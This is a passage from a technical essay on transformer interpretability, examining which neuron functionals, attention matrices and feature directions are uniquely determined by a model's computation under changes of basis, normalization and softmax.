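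If $s$ squares its input, $s''$ is always 2 and every point gives the same Hessian, which is why $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ allowed so many choices. With GELU, different points give different mixtures of the same rank-one matrices, and enough mixtures can determine the individual matrices. ReLU has no second derivative at its bend, but the jump in slope there can also be used to determine them.

Stacking the Hessians from many points gives a three-way table of numbers, called a tensor. Each neuron contributes one term, the outer product of its functional, the same functional again, and the vector of its coefficients at the sampled points. Unlike a matrix, which has many decompositions into outer products, a three-way tensor often has only one.

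A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal says when this is guaranteed. For each list, let $k$ be the largest number such that any $k$ vectors from the list are linearly independent, so that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. In the form given by *Kruskal's theorem* (2009), a decomposition into $r$ terms is unique up to order and scale if

$$r \le \tfrac12(k_1 + k_2 + k_3) - 1.$$

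The condition requires that the vectors be varied enough and that there not be too many of them. For an MLP in which any $d$ functionals are independent, $k_1 = k_2 = d$. If the coefficient lists of all $r$ neurons are also independent, $k_3 = r$ and the condition becomes $r \le 2d - 2$. So such a layer can have almost twice as many functionals as the stream has dimensions and still have a guaranteed unique decomposition.

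For d = 768 the limit is 1,534, about half of the 3,072 neurons in one GPT-2 MLP. *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021) gives the condition for any number of lists, and each additional list of sufficiently varied vectors raises the limit by d − 1. Including the neurons' output vectors raises it to 2,301. Adding third derivatives raises it to 3,068, four short of the total, and adding fourth derivatives raises it to 3,835.

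The functionals can still be uniquely determined above the limit, because the condition is sufficient but in general not necessary (Rhodes, 2009, *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*). In *Finite Sample Identification of Wide Shallow Neural Networks with Biases*, Fornasier, Klock and colleagues (2022) find the directions of the rows from Hessians alone and prove recovery for numbers of neurons that grow almost as fast as $d^2$. Their experiments worked up to about $d^2/2$ neurons, or 295,000 for $d = 768$. Beyond that, the neurons' rank-one matrices span all symmetric matrices, so Hessians can no longer distinguish them from other rank-one matrices.

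That leaves a wide margin for GPT-2, but the theorem doesn't cover GPT-2. Fornasier and colleagues assume rows drawn at random, a known number of neurons and biases within a narrow range. They also require the activation function's second derivative to be monotonic over that range. The sigmoid meets this requirement, but GELU doesn't, because its second derivative peaks at zero. The functionals in a trained MLP are plausibly unique, but these results don't prove it.

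The Hessian formula also holds only for one MLP at a time. As *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) explains, a second hidden layer mixes the first layer's rows in proportions that depend on the input, so the Hessian is no longer a sum of fixed rank-one matrices. This limit matters less to interpretability researchers than to someone trying to copy a secret network, because researchers who have the weights can feed any vector into a single layer. The formula doesn't show how much curvature trained MLPs have on real text, which has to be measured.

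### Bilinear MLPs as a worked case

The quadratic case also occurs in language models. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated MLPs without the activation function, whose neurons multiply two linear readings of the stream. These perform almost as well as SwiGLU on language modelling. For any output direction, the layer computes exactly

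$$x^T Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^T x)^2,$$

where $Q$ is a symmetric matrix that one can calculate from the weights. The vectors $v_i$ are its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to one another, and the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give their importance. In this formula each $v_i$ acts as a functional.

A single output direction gives only one quadratic reader, which doesn't determine the $v_i$ by itself. Requiring them to be perpendicular singles them out, so they depend on the stored coordinates, as singular vectors do. A change of basis is sure to preserve only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. Analysing several output directions jointly would use the kind of extra constraint that $x_1^2 + 2x_2^2$ supplied above. Pearce and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, partly because they expect perpendicularity to limit how interpretable the eigenvectors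 are.

The eigenvectors are still informative in practice. In classifiers trained on MNIST, the most important eigenvectors for each digit look like strokes of that digit when mapped back to the image through the embedding. Across training runs, the top eigenvectors had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9. Comparing these patterns as images doesn't depend on the hidden coordinates, because the pixels are the same in every run.

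Pearce and colleagues also trained a six-layer bilinear transformer on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after its MLPs. One output feature promotes words such as "good" after a negation. Its strongest inputs pair a negation feature with a negative-sentiment feature, and neither has much effect without the other. The matrix $Q$ for this output has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. Their eigenvectors alone predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

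A two-dimensional version explains the pair of eigenvalues. Let $x_1$ be the strength of negation and $x_2$ the strength of negative sentiment, and let the output be their product. With the diagonal readings $u$ and $v$ from before,

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12u^2 - \tfrac12v^2.$$

If only one feature is present, $u^2$ and $v^2$ are equal and cancel. If both have strength 1, then $u^2 = 2$ and $v^2 = 0$, so the output is 1. The eigenvectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) up to scale, and each reads a combination of both features. A bilinear neuron could compute the same product with different functionals, the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which reads one feature.

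The features in this example came from a sparse autoencoder, not from the weights, and Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked the circuit. In larger samples from three language models, two eigenvectors were enough to reach a correlation above 0.75 for most output features on inputs where the feature was active. This is evidence that only a few functionals matter for each output, but not that each functional corresponds to one concept.

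### A functional that belongs to neither feature

An ordinary ReLU neuron can detect the same combination. Let two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and strengths of either 0 or 1, and let the neuron compute

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The neuron outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Its hyperplane determines the functional (1, 1) up to scale, but the functionals that measure the two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

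The neuron gives 1 both for the stream vector (1, 1), where both features are present, and for (2, 0), where the first feature is twice as strong and the second is absent. Its output therefore doesn't single out (1, 1) as the direction of a third feature, "both present". Its behaviour is also compatible with many other pairs of feature directions, since each direction can lie anywhere on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$. For example, if the features had the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the neuron would read 1 on each and 2 on their sum, so it would give the same results for all four combinations.

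The bilinear image classifiers of Pearce and colleagues show the difference between functionals and directions in a trained model. To make the network classify images as a particular digit, they needed a pattern that one eigenvector responds to and the others don't. Adding the eigenvector itself would also have activated others, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. They therefore took the ten most important eigenvectors and computed, for each, a pattern on which it reads 1 and the other nine read 0. The eigenvector they used for the digit 3 looks like a 3, but its pattern doesn't. Adding such patterns to images reduced the classifier's accuracy much more than adding the same pixels in random order.

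The direction that changes only one functional depends on which others we want to leave undisturbed. If we choose 768 independent functionals in a stream of width 768, each has exactly one direction, up to scale, that changes it and none of the others. A different selection of 768 from GPT-2's 36,864 functionals generally gives different directions. No direction can change only one functional if the remaining ones already span the space of all functionals.

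### Many neurons sharing the work

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network can detect every pair of features that are present together without dedicating any neuron to a single pair. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons.

In their construction, each neuron instead adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it switches on if at least two features in its subset are present. The next layer detects a particular pair by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both members. Suppose three neurons read the subsets {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {1, 2, 6}. If features 1 and 2 are present, all three neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If features 1 and 5 are present, only the second neuron switches on, and the average is ⅓ instead of 0. This error shrinks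 with more neurons per pair, provided that few features are present at once.

If $m$ input features lie on separate coordinate axes, the number of neurons required can grow more slowly than any power of $m$. If they are in superposition, it grows roughly as $\sqrt m$. In a deep network that repeats such steps and corrects errors between them, the required width grows roughly as $m^{2/3}$.

A neuron's hyperplane in the residual stream can therefore be fully determined without corresponding to any feature or pair of features. Hänni and colleagues distinguish a feature's direction $\phi_k$ from its read-off vector $r_k$, a functional that gives approximately 1 on $\phi_k$ and 0 on the other features. When the inputs are in superposition, a neuron's row is the sum of the read-off vectors for its subset of features, and we can't tell from the sum alone which vectors went into it.

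They also prove that a sufficiently wide MLP with random rows, unrelated to the features, is very likely to allow a linear readout of all pairs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports a related result from a toy model trained on the task. When the first layer was frozen at random values, the readout weights followed a pattern similar to that in the fully trained model. Input weights restricted to two values gave a lower loss than weights from another random distribution, but only by a constant factor.

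It is unclear how much computation of this kind language models perform. The proofs assume that features are either present or absent and that only a few are present at once. They are also asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens as networks become very large. In the one-layer construction, a neuron includes each feature in its subset with probability $\log^2 m/\sqrt n$, where $m$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of neurons. With the natural logarithm, 10,000 features and 3,072 neurons would give 1.5, which exceeds the maximum probability of 1, so the construction can't apply literally to an MLP the size of GPT-2's. Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that their whole way of looking at neural computation could be confused.

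### What would turn functionals into a dictionary

Let the columns of a matrix $\Phi$ be the feature directions. The product

$$G = W_{\text{in}}\Phi$$

lists how strongly each neuron reads each feature. If the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ span all d dimensions, $G$ determines $\Phi$ completely. But the weights provide only $W_{\text{in}}$, and every possible dictionary $\Phi$ gives some table $G$. To find the features from the neurons, we need an assumption about $G$ that only one dictionary satisfies.

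The simplest assumption is that every neuron reads exactly one feature and every feature has a neuron. We can then choose one neuron per feature and look for a direction for each feature on which its neuron reads 1 and the other chosen neurons read 0. In a d-dimensional residual stream with d features, this determines all the directions. It can't work for more than d features, since at most d functionals are independent. The assumption also implies that, with d features, an MLP's neurons have at most d different functionals up to scale, whereas 3,072 neurons will generally have 3,072 different ones.

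An overcomplete dictionary requires a looser version, in which a neuron may read other features weakly as long as its bias keeps it switched off for them, as in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. But weak readings constrain the feature directions only loosely. In 768 dimensions, adding a random unit vector to a unit feature direction turns it by about 45 degrees, but typically changes a unit functional's reading by only about 0.04, which hardly affects any neuron.

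So converting each functional into a direction requires a second assumption, an inner product such as the one from the stream's covariance matrix. The exact claim needed to turn the neurons' functionals into a dictionary is that each neuron responds to one feature, each feature has such a neuron, and a specified inner product relates the feature's direction to the neuron's row.

If neurons share the work, the first part of this claim is false. Each row might instead be a sum of only a few read-off vectors. We could then look for a list of vectors such that each of the 3,072 rows combines only a few of them, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. This may work if each neuron reads a small subset of the features, but in the construction of Hänni and colleagues the subsets can be very large. When $m$ features share a stream whose width $d$ is close to the minimum of roughly $\sqrt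 m$, each neuron reads on the order of $m^{3/4}$ of them, which is more than the number of dimensions. Any row is then also a combination of at most $d$ read-off vectors, so the sparsest explanation of the row is not the one the network was built from. The features in that construction are sparse only in that few of them are present on any one input, which is a property of the data and can't be determined from the neurons' hyperplanes.

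## What softmax fixes, in attention and at the output

An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which fixes the functional that each neuron reads. Softmax acts on a whole list of scores, so what it fixes depends on what the list contains. The list has one score per token position in an attention head, and one per vocabulary token at the output.

### The score matrix of an attention head

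Leaving normalization aside, we can write the score between positions $t$ and $j$ directly in terms of their stream vectors:

$$s_{tj} = \frac{x_t^T M x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad M = W_Q^T W_K.$$

The $d \times d$ matrix $M$ has rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. In GPT-2 small, it is a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64. Re-basing turns $M$ into $A^{-T}MA^{-1}$, where $A^{-T}$ is the transpose of $A^{-1}$, and every score stays the same.

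After the softmax, the attention weights at position $t$ satisfy

$$\log\frac{a_{tj}}{a_{ti}} = \frac{x_t^T M (x_j - x_i)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

If the stream vectors vary enough across texts, these ratios determine every entry of $M$. They determine nothing more about the queries and keys, because the attention weights depend on the queries and keys only through $M$. Each coordinate of the attention softmax's input corresponds to a token position, not to a direction in the residual stream.

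Within one text, a head does single out functionals at the querying position. It attends equally to positions $i$ and $j$ when $x_t^T M(x_j - x_i) = 0$, and the vectors $x_t$ that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane. This hyperplane depends on the vectors at $i$ and $j$, whereas an MLP neuron's hyperplane is the same for every text. In a GPT-2 head, every functional produced this way is a combination of the 64 rows of $W_Q$.

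### The freedom inside a head

Many pairs of query and key matrices give the same $M$. Let $R$ be any invertible matrix with $d_{\text{head}}$ rows and columns, and replace $W_Q$ by $RW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $R^{-T}W_K$. Then

$$(RW_Q)^T(R^{-T}W_K) = W_Q^T R^T R^{-T} W_K = W_Q^T W_K.$$

Each head has its own $R$, and in a head of width 64 we can choose all 4,096 entries of $R$ freely without changing the stream.

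A single row of $W_Q$ therefore has no special role, unlike a row of $W_{\text{in}}$. Suppose that a head computes the score $x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$, where $x$ is the vector at the querying position and $y$ is the vector at the attended position. This equals

$$(x_1 + x_2)\,y_1 + x_2\,(y_2 - y_1).$$

The first row of $W_Q$ can read $x_1$ or $x_1 + x_2$, as long as the second row of $W_K$ changes to compensate. The head's behaviour fixes the span of the query rows, the span of the key rows, and how the two spans pair up.

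The value and output matrices have the same kind of freedom. The head adds $W_O\sum_j a_{tj}W_V x_j$ to the stream. Because averaging is linear, this sum depends on the two matrices only through their product $N = W_O W_V$, so we can replace $W_V$ by $SW_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O S^{-1}$ for any invertible $S$ without changing it.

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, checked this second freedom on random matrices the size of those in BERT-Base, an older language model with 12 heads of width 64. Over 50 random choices of $S$ at each of seven scales, the average relative change in the output was $1.84 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. The algebra holds whatever this check shows, but the figure is surprisingly small, because some of the matrices reportedly stretched one direction almost 500 million times more than another, which normally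 magnifies rounding errors.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats $M$ and $N$ as the canonical description of a head, and matches heads between separately trained models by comparing these products instead of the four matrices. The paper also points out that one head can be split into two with the same $M$, each carrying part of $N$. So what the layer computes doesn't determine even the number of heads.

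### Rotary embeddings and key biases

Rotary position embeddings, which Llama 3 and many other models use, remove most of the freedom between queries and keys. The model splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed. The score becomes

$$s_{tj} = \frac{x_t^T W_Q^T\, \Theta_{j-t}\, W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

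where $\Theta_{j-t}$ rotates each pair by its speed times the offset $j-t$. A head now has one score matrix for every offset, and a change by $R$ has to preserve all of them. If the rows of $W_Q$ and of $W_K$ are independent, this requires

$$R^T\,\Theta_s = \Theta_s R^T \quad \text{for every offset } s.$$

In a head with a single coordinate pair, a query $(q_1, q_2)$ and a key $(k_1, k_2)$ have inner product $q_1k_1 + q_2k_2$ at offset zero and $q_2k_1 - q_1k_2$ at an offset that produces a quarter turn. Doubling $q_1$ and halving $k_1$ preserves the first expression but turns the second into $\tfrac12 q_2k_1 - 2q_1k_2$. Rotating the query and the key by the same angle preserves both expressions, and so does doubling the whole query and halving the whole key.

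When pairs rotate at different speeds, $R$ can't mix them. It can only rotate and scale each pair separately, which leaves 64 free numbers in a head of width 64 instead of 4,096. Rotary embeddings thus fix 32 planes of query functionals and 32 of key functionals, but no single functional within a plane. If a model rotates only some of the coordinates, $R$ can still mix the others freely among themselves.

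Some models add a bias $b_K$ to every key. Without rotary embeddings, this adds the same term, $q_t^T b_K$, to every score at position $t$, so the softmax weights are the same whatever the value of $b_K$. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give the weights 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 7 and 6. With rotary embeddings, the extra term is $q_t^T\Theta_{j-t}b_K$, which varies with the attended position $j$ and so affects the weights. A query bias $b_Q$ adds $b_Q^T W_K x_j$, which depends on the attended token and so can change the weights even without rotary embeddings.

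### Singular vectors and eigenvectors

The singular value decomposition of $M$ seems to offer a natural list of directions. It writes the score, up to the factor $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, as

$$x_t^T M x_j = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(u_i^T x_t)(v_i^T x_j),$$

so each term pairs something read at the querying position with something read at the attended position. But every choice of $R$ gives such a sum. As with a single reader, the singular vectors stand out only once an inner product is given.

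For example, let the score be $2x_1y_1 + x_2y_2$. The singular values are 2 and 1, and the first pair of singular vectors reads $x_1$ and $y_1$. After re-basing by the matrix $A$ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the score matrix has rows (3, −4) and (−4, 6), with singular values of about 8.77 and 0.23. In the original coordinates, its first singular vector reads a multiple of $0.56x_1 - 0.44x_2$. The scores are the same, but we would now say the head compares different properties of the tokens. An independently justified inner product, such as the causal inner product, would give the same description of the head in both networks.

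Cirrincione calls some heads directional using a measure with a similar problem. The measure is the size of the antisymmetric part of $M$, $(M - M^T)/2$, divided by the size of $M$. The antisymmetric part reflects how the score changes when two tokens swap roles. Re-basing preserves the split between the symmetric and antisymmetric parts but can change their relative sizes. If $M$ has rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the measure is 0.71 in the original network and 0.20 after re-basing by $A$. A rotation would leave the measure unchanged.

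The matrix $N$ behaves differently because it maps one stream vector to another, so re-basing turns it into $ANA^{-1}$. If $f$ is an eigenvector of $N$, with $Nf = \lambda f$, then $Af$ is an eigenvector of the re-based matrix with the same $\lambda$, which makes the eigenvectors equivariant. A head of width 64 can single out up to 64 directions this way, changing only the strength or sign of each. This requires neither an inner product nor a nonlinear operation, because the head reads from and writes to the same stream. It is therefore an exception to the idea that only nonlinear operations can single out directions. The eigenvectors need not correspond to features.

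### Is attention almost linear near a given input?

If the attention weights were constant, a head would be linear in the stream and $M$ would have no effect. Cirrincione argues that attention is close to this case. The paper's proposition is that, near any input, a stack of attention layers with skip connections is approximately a linear map plus a constant, with the attention weights frozen at their values for that input. A corollary is that the MLP's GELU supplies curvature that attention cannot.

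But the proof uses the full derivative of the attention layer, which includes the change in the attention weights. Freezing those weights gives a different approximation. If a head attends to two positions whose values are 1 and 0, and the first score exceeds the second by $u$, the output is the sigmoid of $u$.

| Score difference $u$ | Actual output | Frozen weights | Full derivative at $u = 0$ |
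|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

Treating the attention weights as fixed leaves out the effect of the score entirely. The full derivative is accurate for small changes but not for large ones, so attention is nonlinear.

The proof also uses only the smoothness of attention. An MLP with GELU is smooth too, so it has the same kind of linear approximation near every input, and the proposition can't show that attention is closer to linear than an MLP is. How close attention is to linear depends on how much the weights move under changes of a realistic size. If one score is 10 higher than the other, the first position has more than 99.99% of the weight, and changing the difference by 1 barely changes the weights. The head then acts almost linearly on the attended vector. Near $u = 0$, the same change moves almost a quarter of the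 weight.

Cirrincione also claims that no stack of attention layers can produce directions outside the span of the original token vectors. This contradicts the paper's own theorem about skip connections, which shows that attention usually increases the number of dimensions the vectors span. For example, if all the vectors are multiples of (1, 0) and a head's $N$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), the head writes a new direction without an MLP.

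The paper's title refers to another claim, that no later linear map can recover one head's contribution once the outputs of several heads are added. This is too strong for the attention output alone. In BERT-Base, 12 heads with 64 values each fill exactly 768 dimensions, and Cirrincione acknowledges that the map from all the heads' values to the summed output is generically one-to-one. Such a map has a linear inverse that recovers every head's values. Recovering them in a later layer is harder because that layer receives the attention output mixed with everything else in the stream.

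### What the output probabilities determine

At the end of the network, the unembedding gives token $y$ the score $w_y x$, where $w_y$ is a row of $W_U$ and $x$ is the final stream vector after the last normalization. These scores are called logits, and the probabilities satisfy

$$\log\frac{p(y)}{p(y')} = (w_y - w_{y'})\,x.$$

Adding the same vector to every row $w_y$ shifts all logits equally and leaves the softmax output unchanged. So only the differences between rows affect the model's behaviour.

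At the output, the axes that softmax distinguishes are vocabulary tokens, which have a fixed meaning outside the network. We can't replace the logit of "cat" with a mixture of the logits of "cat" and "dog" without changing the model's predictions. Each token therefore gives one functional, up to the shift common to all tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so its smallest version has about 65 functionals per dimension of the residual stream.

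These functionals severely limit how two models with the same outputs can differ in their final vectors, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove. Let $f(c)$ and $f'(c)$ be the final vectors of two models of width d for the context $c$. Choose a reference token and d other tokens, and let the rows of $L$ be the differences between the other tokens' unembedding rows and the reference token's row. Let $L'$ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. If both models give the same probabilities, their log ratios agree, so

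$$L f(c) = L' f'(c) \quad \text{for every context } c.$$

The *diversity condition* says that one can choose the tokens so that $L$ and $L'$ are invertible. It then follows that

$$f'(c) = A f(c), \qquad A = L'^{-1}L,$$

with the same invertible matrix $A$ for all contexts.

In two dimensions, suppose the differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model and (1, −1) and (−1, 2) in the second. If the log ratios in some context are 2 and 1, the first model's final vector must be (2, 1) and the second's must be (5, 3). In this and every other context, the matrix $A$ with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) maps the first model's final vector to the second's.

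The theorem is the converse of the invariance argument for the last layer. Re-basing shows that every invertible $A$ is possible, and the theorem shows that no other map is. This rules out the nonlinear relabellings from earlier, even if the two networks have different architectures before their final layer. But all $d^2$ entries of $A$ remain undetermined, so the output softmax doesn't narrow the choice of basis.

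The diversity condition requires at least d + 1 tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2's vocabulary is far larger than its width, so the condition is easy to meet. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes it as a condition on the model more than on the data, because it amounts to the unembedding having full rank.

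Roeder and colleagues also compared the four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They kept the largest principal components of each model's activations and measured how well linear maps could align them. The last layer matched much better across models than three earlier layers did, as they expected. This is only indirect support for the theorem, because the four models have different widths and don't give the same probabilities. Which principal components are largest also depends on the basis, which the theorem doesn't determine.

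### Models with unused dimensions

Without the diversity condition, part of the final vector can be arbitrary. Suppose the vector has three coordinates, but every difference between unembedding rows has a zero third coordinate. One model might store zero in the vector's third coordinate, and another might store the square of the first. Their outputs agree, but no linear map turns the first model's vectors into the second's.

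In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to such models and to pairs of models with different widths. They project the final vectors and the unembedding differences onto the subspaces that contribute to the logits. Two next-token predictors have the same output probabilities exactly when invertible linear maps relate these projected parts while preserving their products. The dimension of the relevant part, which they call the model's effective complexity, is the same for all models with the same output probabilities.

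They use this result to ask which linear patterns such models must share. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" might be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest" in the unembedding. Within the relevant subspace, this happens exactly when

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy})}{p(\text{easiest})} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky})}{p(\text{luckiest})}$$

in every context, for some nonzero constant $\beta$. So this kind of parallelism is a fact about the model's predictions, and any model with the same predictions must have it too. Nothing in the mathematics requires the words to be related in meaning. Marconato and colleagues note that random strings could have parallel differences as well, and suggest that the meaningful cases reflect regularities in human text.

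A similar result covers some linear probes. Suppose we append "Is the text written in English?" to a text, and the part of the final vector that separates "yes" from "no" depends linearly on the final vector before the question. A linear probe on the earlier vector can then predict the model's answer. If this linear dependence involves only the relevant subspaces, it holds in all models with the same output probabilities or in none. This is a reason to expect some linear findings to carry over between equivalent models, but the result doesn't extend to angles or lengths.

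### Models that agree only approximately

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the first distribution. Training a language model to predict the next token amounts to reducing its KL divergence from the data distribution.

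Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their final vectors are far from linearly related. A small version of their construction has four tokens, a, b, c and d, whose unembedding vectors have length 10 and point east, north, west and south. In each context, the final vector has length 1 and points toward the correct token. The second model swaps the directions of b and c, for both the unembedding vectors and the final vectors. Both models give the correct token a probability of about 99.99%, and their KL divergence is about 0.00045. But no linear map takes the first model's final vectors to the second's. The final vectors for a and c add up to zero in the first model, and a linear map would preserve that, but in the second model they are at right angles.

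The models differ in how they rank the wrong answers. The KL divergence gives these answers almost no weight because their probabilities are small, even though their logits differ by as much as 10. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, some trained image classifiers that performed similarly well also had very different representations, apparently for a similar reason. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations.

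*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares logits directly, after subtracting each model's average logit to remove the common shift. Its distance is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of logits, which is about 14 in the four-token example. The paper proves that if this distance is small enough relative to how much the logits vary, the two models' final vectors must be nearly linearly related.

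A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if every token has a probability of at least $\tau$ in both models, for some $\tau$ below one third:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the bound multiplies the KL divergence by at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would still allow a squared logit distance of more than 23,000. Nielsen and colleagues say the bound gives no useful guarantee in practice. When they trained image models to imitate a teacher, matching logits preserved the teacher's linearly decodable concepts better than minimizing the KL divergence did.

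Even perfect agreement would not determine the basis. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tests this with changes of basis that stretch some directions up to 10,000 times more than others. A geometry computed from the output probabilities stays the same up to rounding error, while the measures computed from activations degrade. The output geometry avoids the arbitrary choice of basis by comparing contexts through their predictions, but for the same reason it can't define an angle between two feature directions in the stream.

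## Normalization narrows the free changes of basis to rotations

The invariance argument left out normalization. Before any reader receives the stream vector, normalization divides it by a number that depends on its length. A change of basis that alters lengths therefore changes what the readers receive.

### Dividing by the length

The root mean square in RMSNorm is the vector's length $\lVert x \rVert$ divided by $\sqrt d$. If we leave the learned gains $\gamma$ aside and let the next matrix absorb the constant $\sqrt d$, a reader computes $Rx/\lVert x \rVert$. After re-basing by $A$ with the usual compensation, it computes

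$$\frac{RA^{-1}Ax}{\lVert Ax \rVert} = \frac{Rx}{\lVert Ax \rVert}.$$

The matrix $A$ cancels only in the numerator. Suppose $A$ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) and the reader is again (3, −1). For $x = (2, 1)$, $A$ increases the length from 2.24 to 5.83, so the reading falls from 2.24 to 0.86. For $x = (1, -1)$, it reduces the length from 1.41 to 1, so the reading rises from 2.83 to 4. Because one reading falls and the other rises, multiplying the reader by a constant cannot correct both.

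A different reader $R'$ doesn't help either. It would have to satisfy

$$R'Ax = \frac{\lVert Ax \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}\,Rx \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The left side is linear in $x$. If the layer's readers span all $d$ dimensions, the right side is linear only if multiplying each $x$ by $\lVert Ax \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ is a linear map. This map rescales each vector without changing its direction, and the only linear maps that do this are multiples of the identity. So $\lVert Ax \rVert = c\,\lVert x \rVert$ with the same $c$ for all $x$, which means $A = cQ$ for some $Q$ in $O(d)$.

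All these matrices do work. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove it for every $Q$ and call the result computational invariance. The factor $c$ is harmless because RMSNorm returns the same vector for $x$ and $2x$. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so on a computer the scale is free only approximately.)

### An inner product without axes

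For d = 768, an invertible matrix has 589,824 entries that we can choose. A rotation has 768 · 767 / 2 = 294,528 free parameters, and the overall scale adds one, so normalization removes about half of the freedom. Leaving out the scale, the difference is 295,296, which is the number of entries we can choose freely in a symmetric 768 × 768 matrix, such as the one that defines an inner product.

We could still use any other $A$ if the new network replaced the length by the right expression. For the example matrix, the squared length $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ becomes

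$$2y_1^2 - 6y_1y_2 + 5y_2^2$$

in the new coordinates, which gives 5 at $y = (5, 3)$, the squared length of (2, 1). A standard transformer doesn't offer this option, since RMSNorm always adds up plain squares. But the formula shows what normalization contributes. It is the same sum of squares that, as an MLP output, fixed lengths and angles and favoured no direction. Normalization supplies an inner product and no axes.

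If normalization is set aside, any full-rank (invertible) linear transformation of the residual stream leaves a transformer's function unchanged, provided the weights compensate. People often omit the condition about normalization, but the claim is false without it.

With normalization, cosine similarities and principal components are the same in all equivalent networks. The angle between two feature directions also affects the computation, because normalization divides every reading by the length of the stream vector. If two features of strength 1 are active together, their sum has length 1.41 when their directions are perpendicular and 1.73 when they are 60 degrees apart. This effect is small in a stream with many other components, and it doesn't show that features with similar directions have similar meanings.

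The inner product also gives each neuron a direction. Let $u = x/\lVert x \rVert$ and consider the neuron

$$\text{ReLU}(3u_1 - u_2 - \sqrt5).$$

Without normalization, a neuron's threshold is a line, such as the one through (2, 1) and (1, −2). This neuron reads the normalized stream, so its threshold is instead the two rays from the origin through those points. It is active for every stream vector within 45 degrees of (3, −1), whatever its length, and most active for vectors along (3, −1). Under a rotation, this direction moves with the stream, so it is equivariant under the remaining changes of basis. Earlier layers still don't have to write along it. The direction (1, 0) gives 95% of the largest possible reading per unit of length, and writing along it may have advantages, such as not disturbing other neurons.

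Normalization singles out one direction for each input, that of the stream vector $x$. Adding a small multiple of $x$ to $x$ changes no reading, while a change at right angles to $x$ has its full effect. The direction of $x$ differs from token to token, so it can't serve as an axis.

Tied embeddings, which use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding as in GPT-2, restrict $A$ to O(d) even without normalization. They also remove the free scale, because doubling the shared matrix doubles every logit. Halving the gains of the final normalization can compensate for this.

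### Learned gains

If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of RMSNorm's learned gains, a reader $R$ computes $RDx/\lVert x \rVert$. Researchers can fold the gains into the reader by replacing $R$ with $RD$ and setting all gains to one. Every rotation is then a free change of basis. Folding also affects measurements, because $RD$ is the matrix that acts on the normalized stream, and its singular vectors generally differ from those of $R$.

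Suppose that we keep the gains explicit and require the output of the whole normalization step to rotate along with its input. Then $D$ has to become $QDQ^T$, and this must again be diagonal. With gains (2, 1) and a rotation by 45 degrees,

$$QDQ^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which no list of gains can express. Swapping the two coordinates is possible and gives the gains (1, 2). Flipping a coordinate's sign is possible too and leaves the gains as they are.

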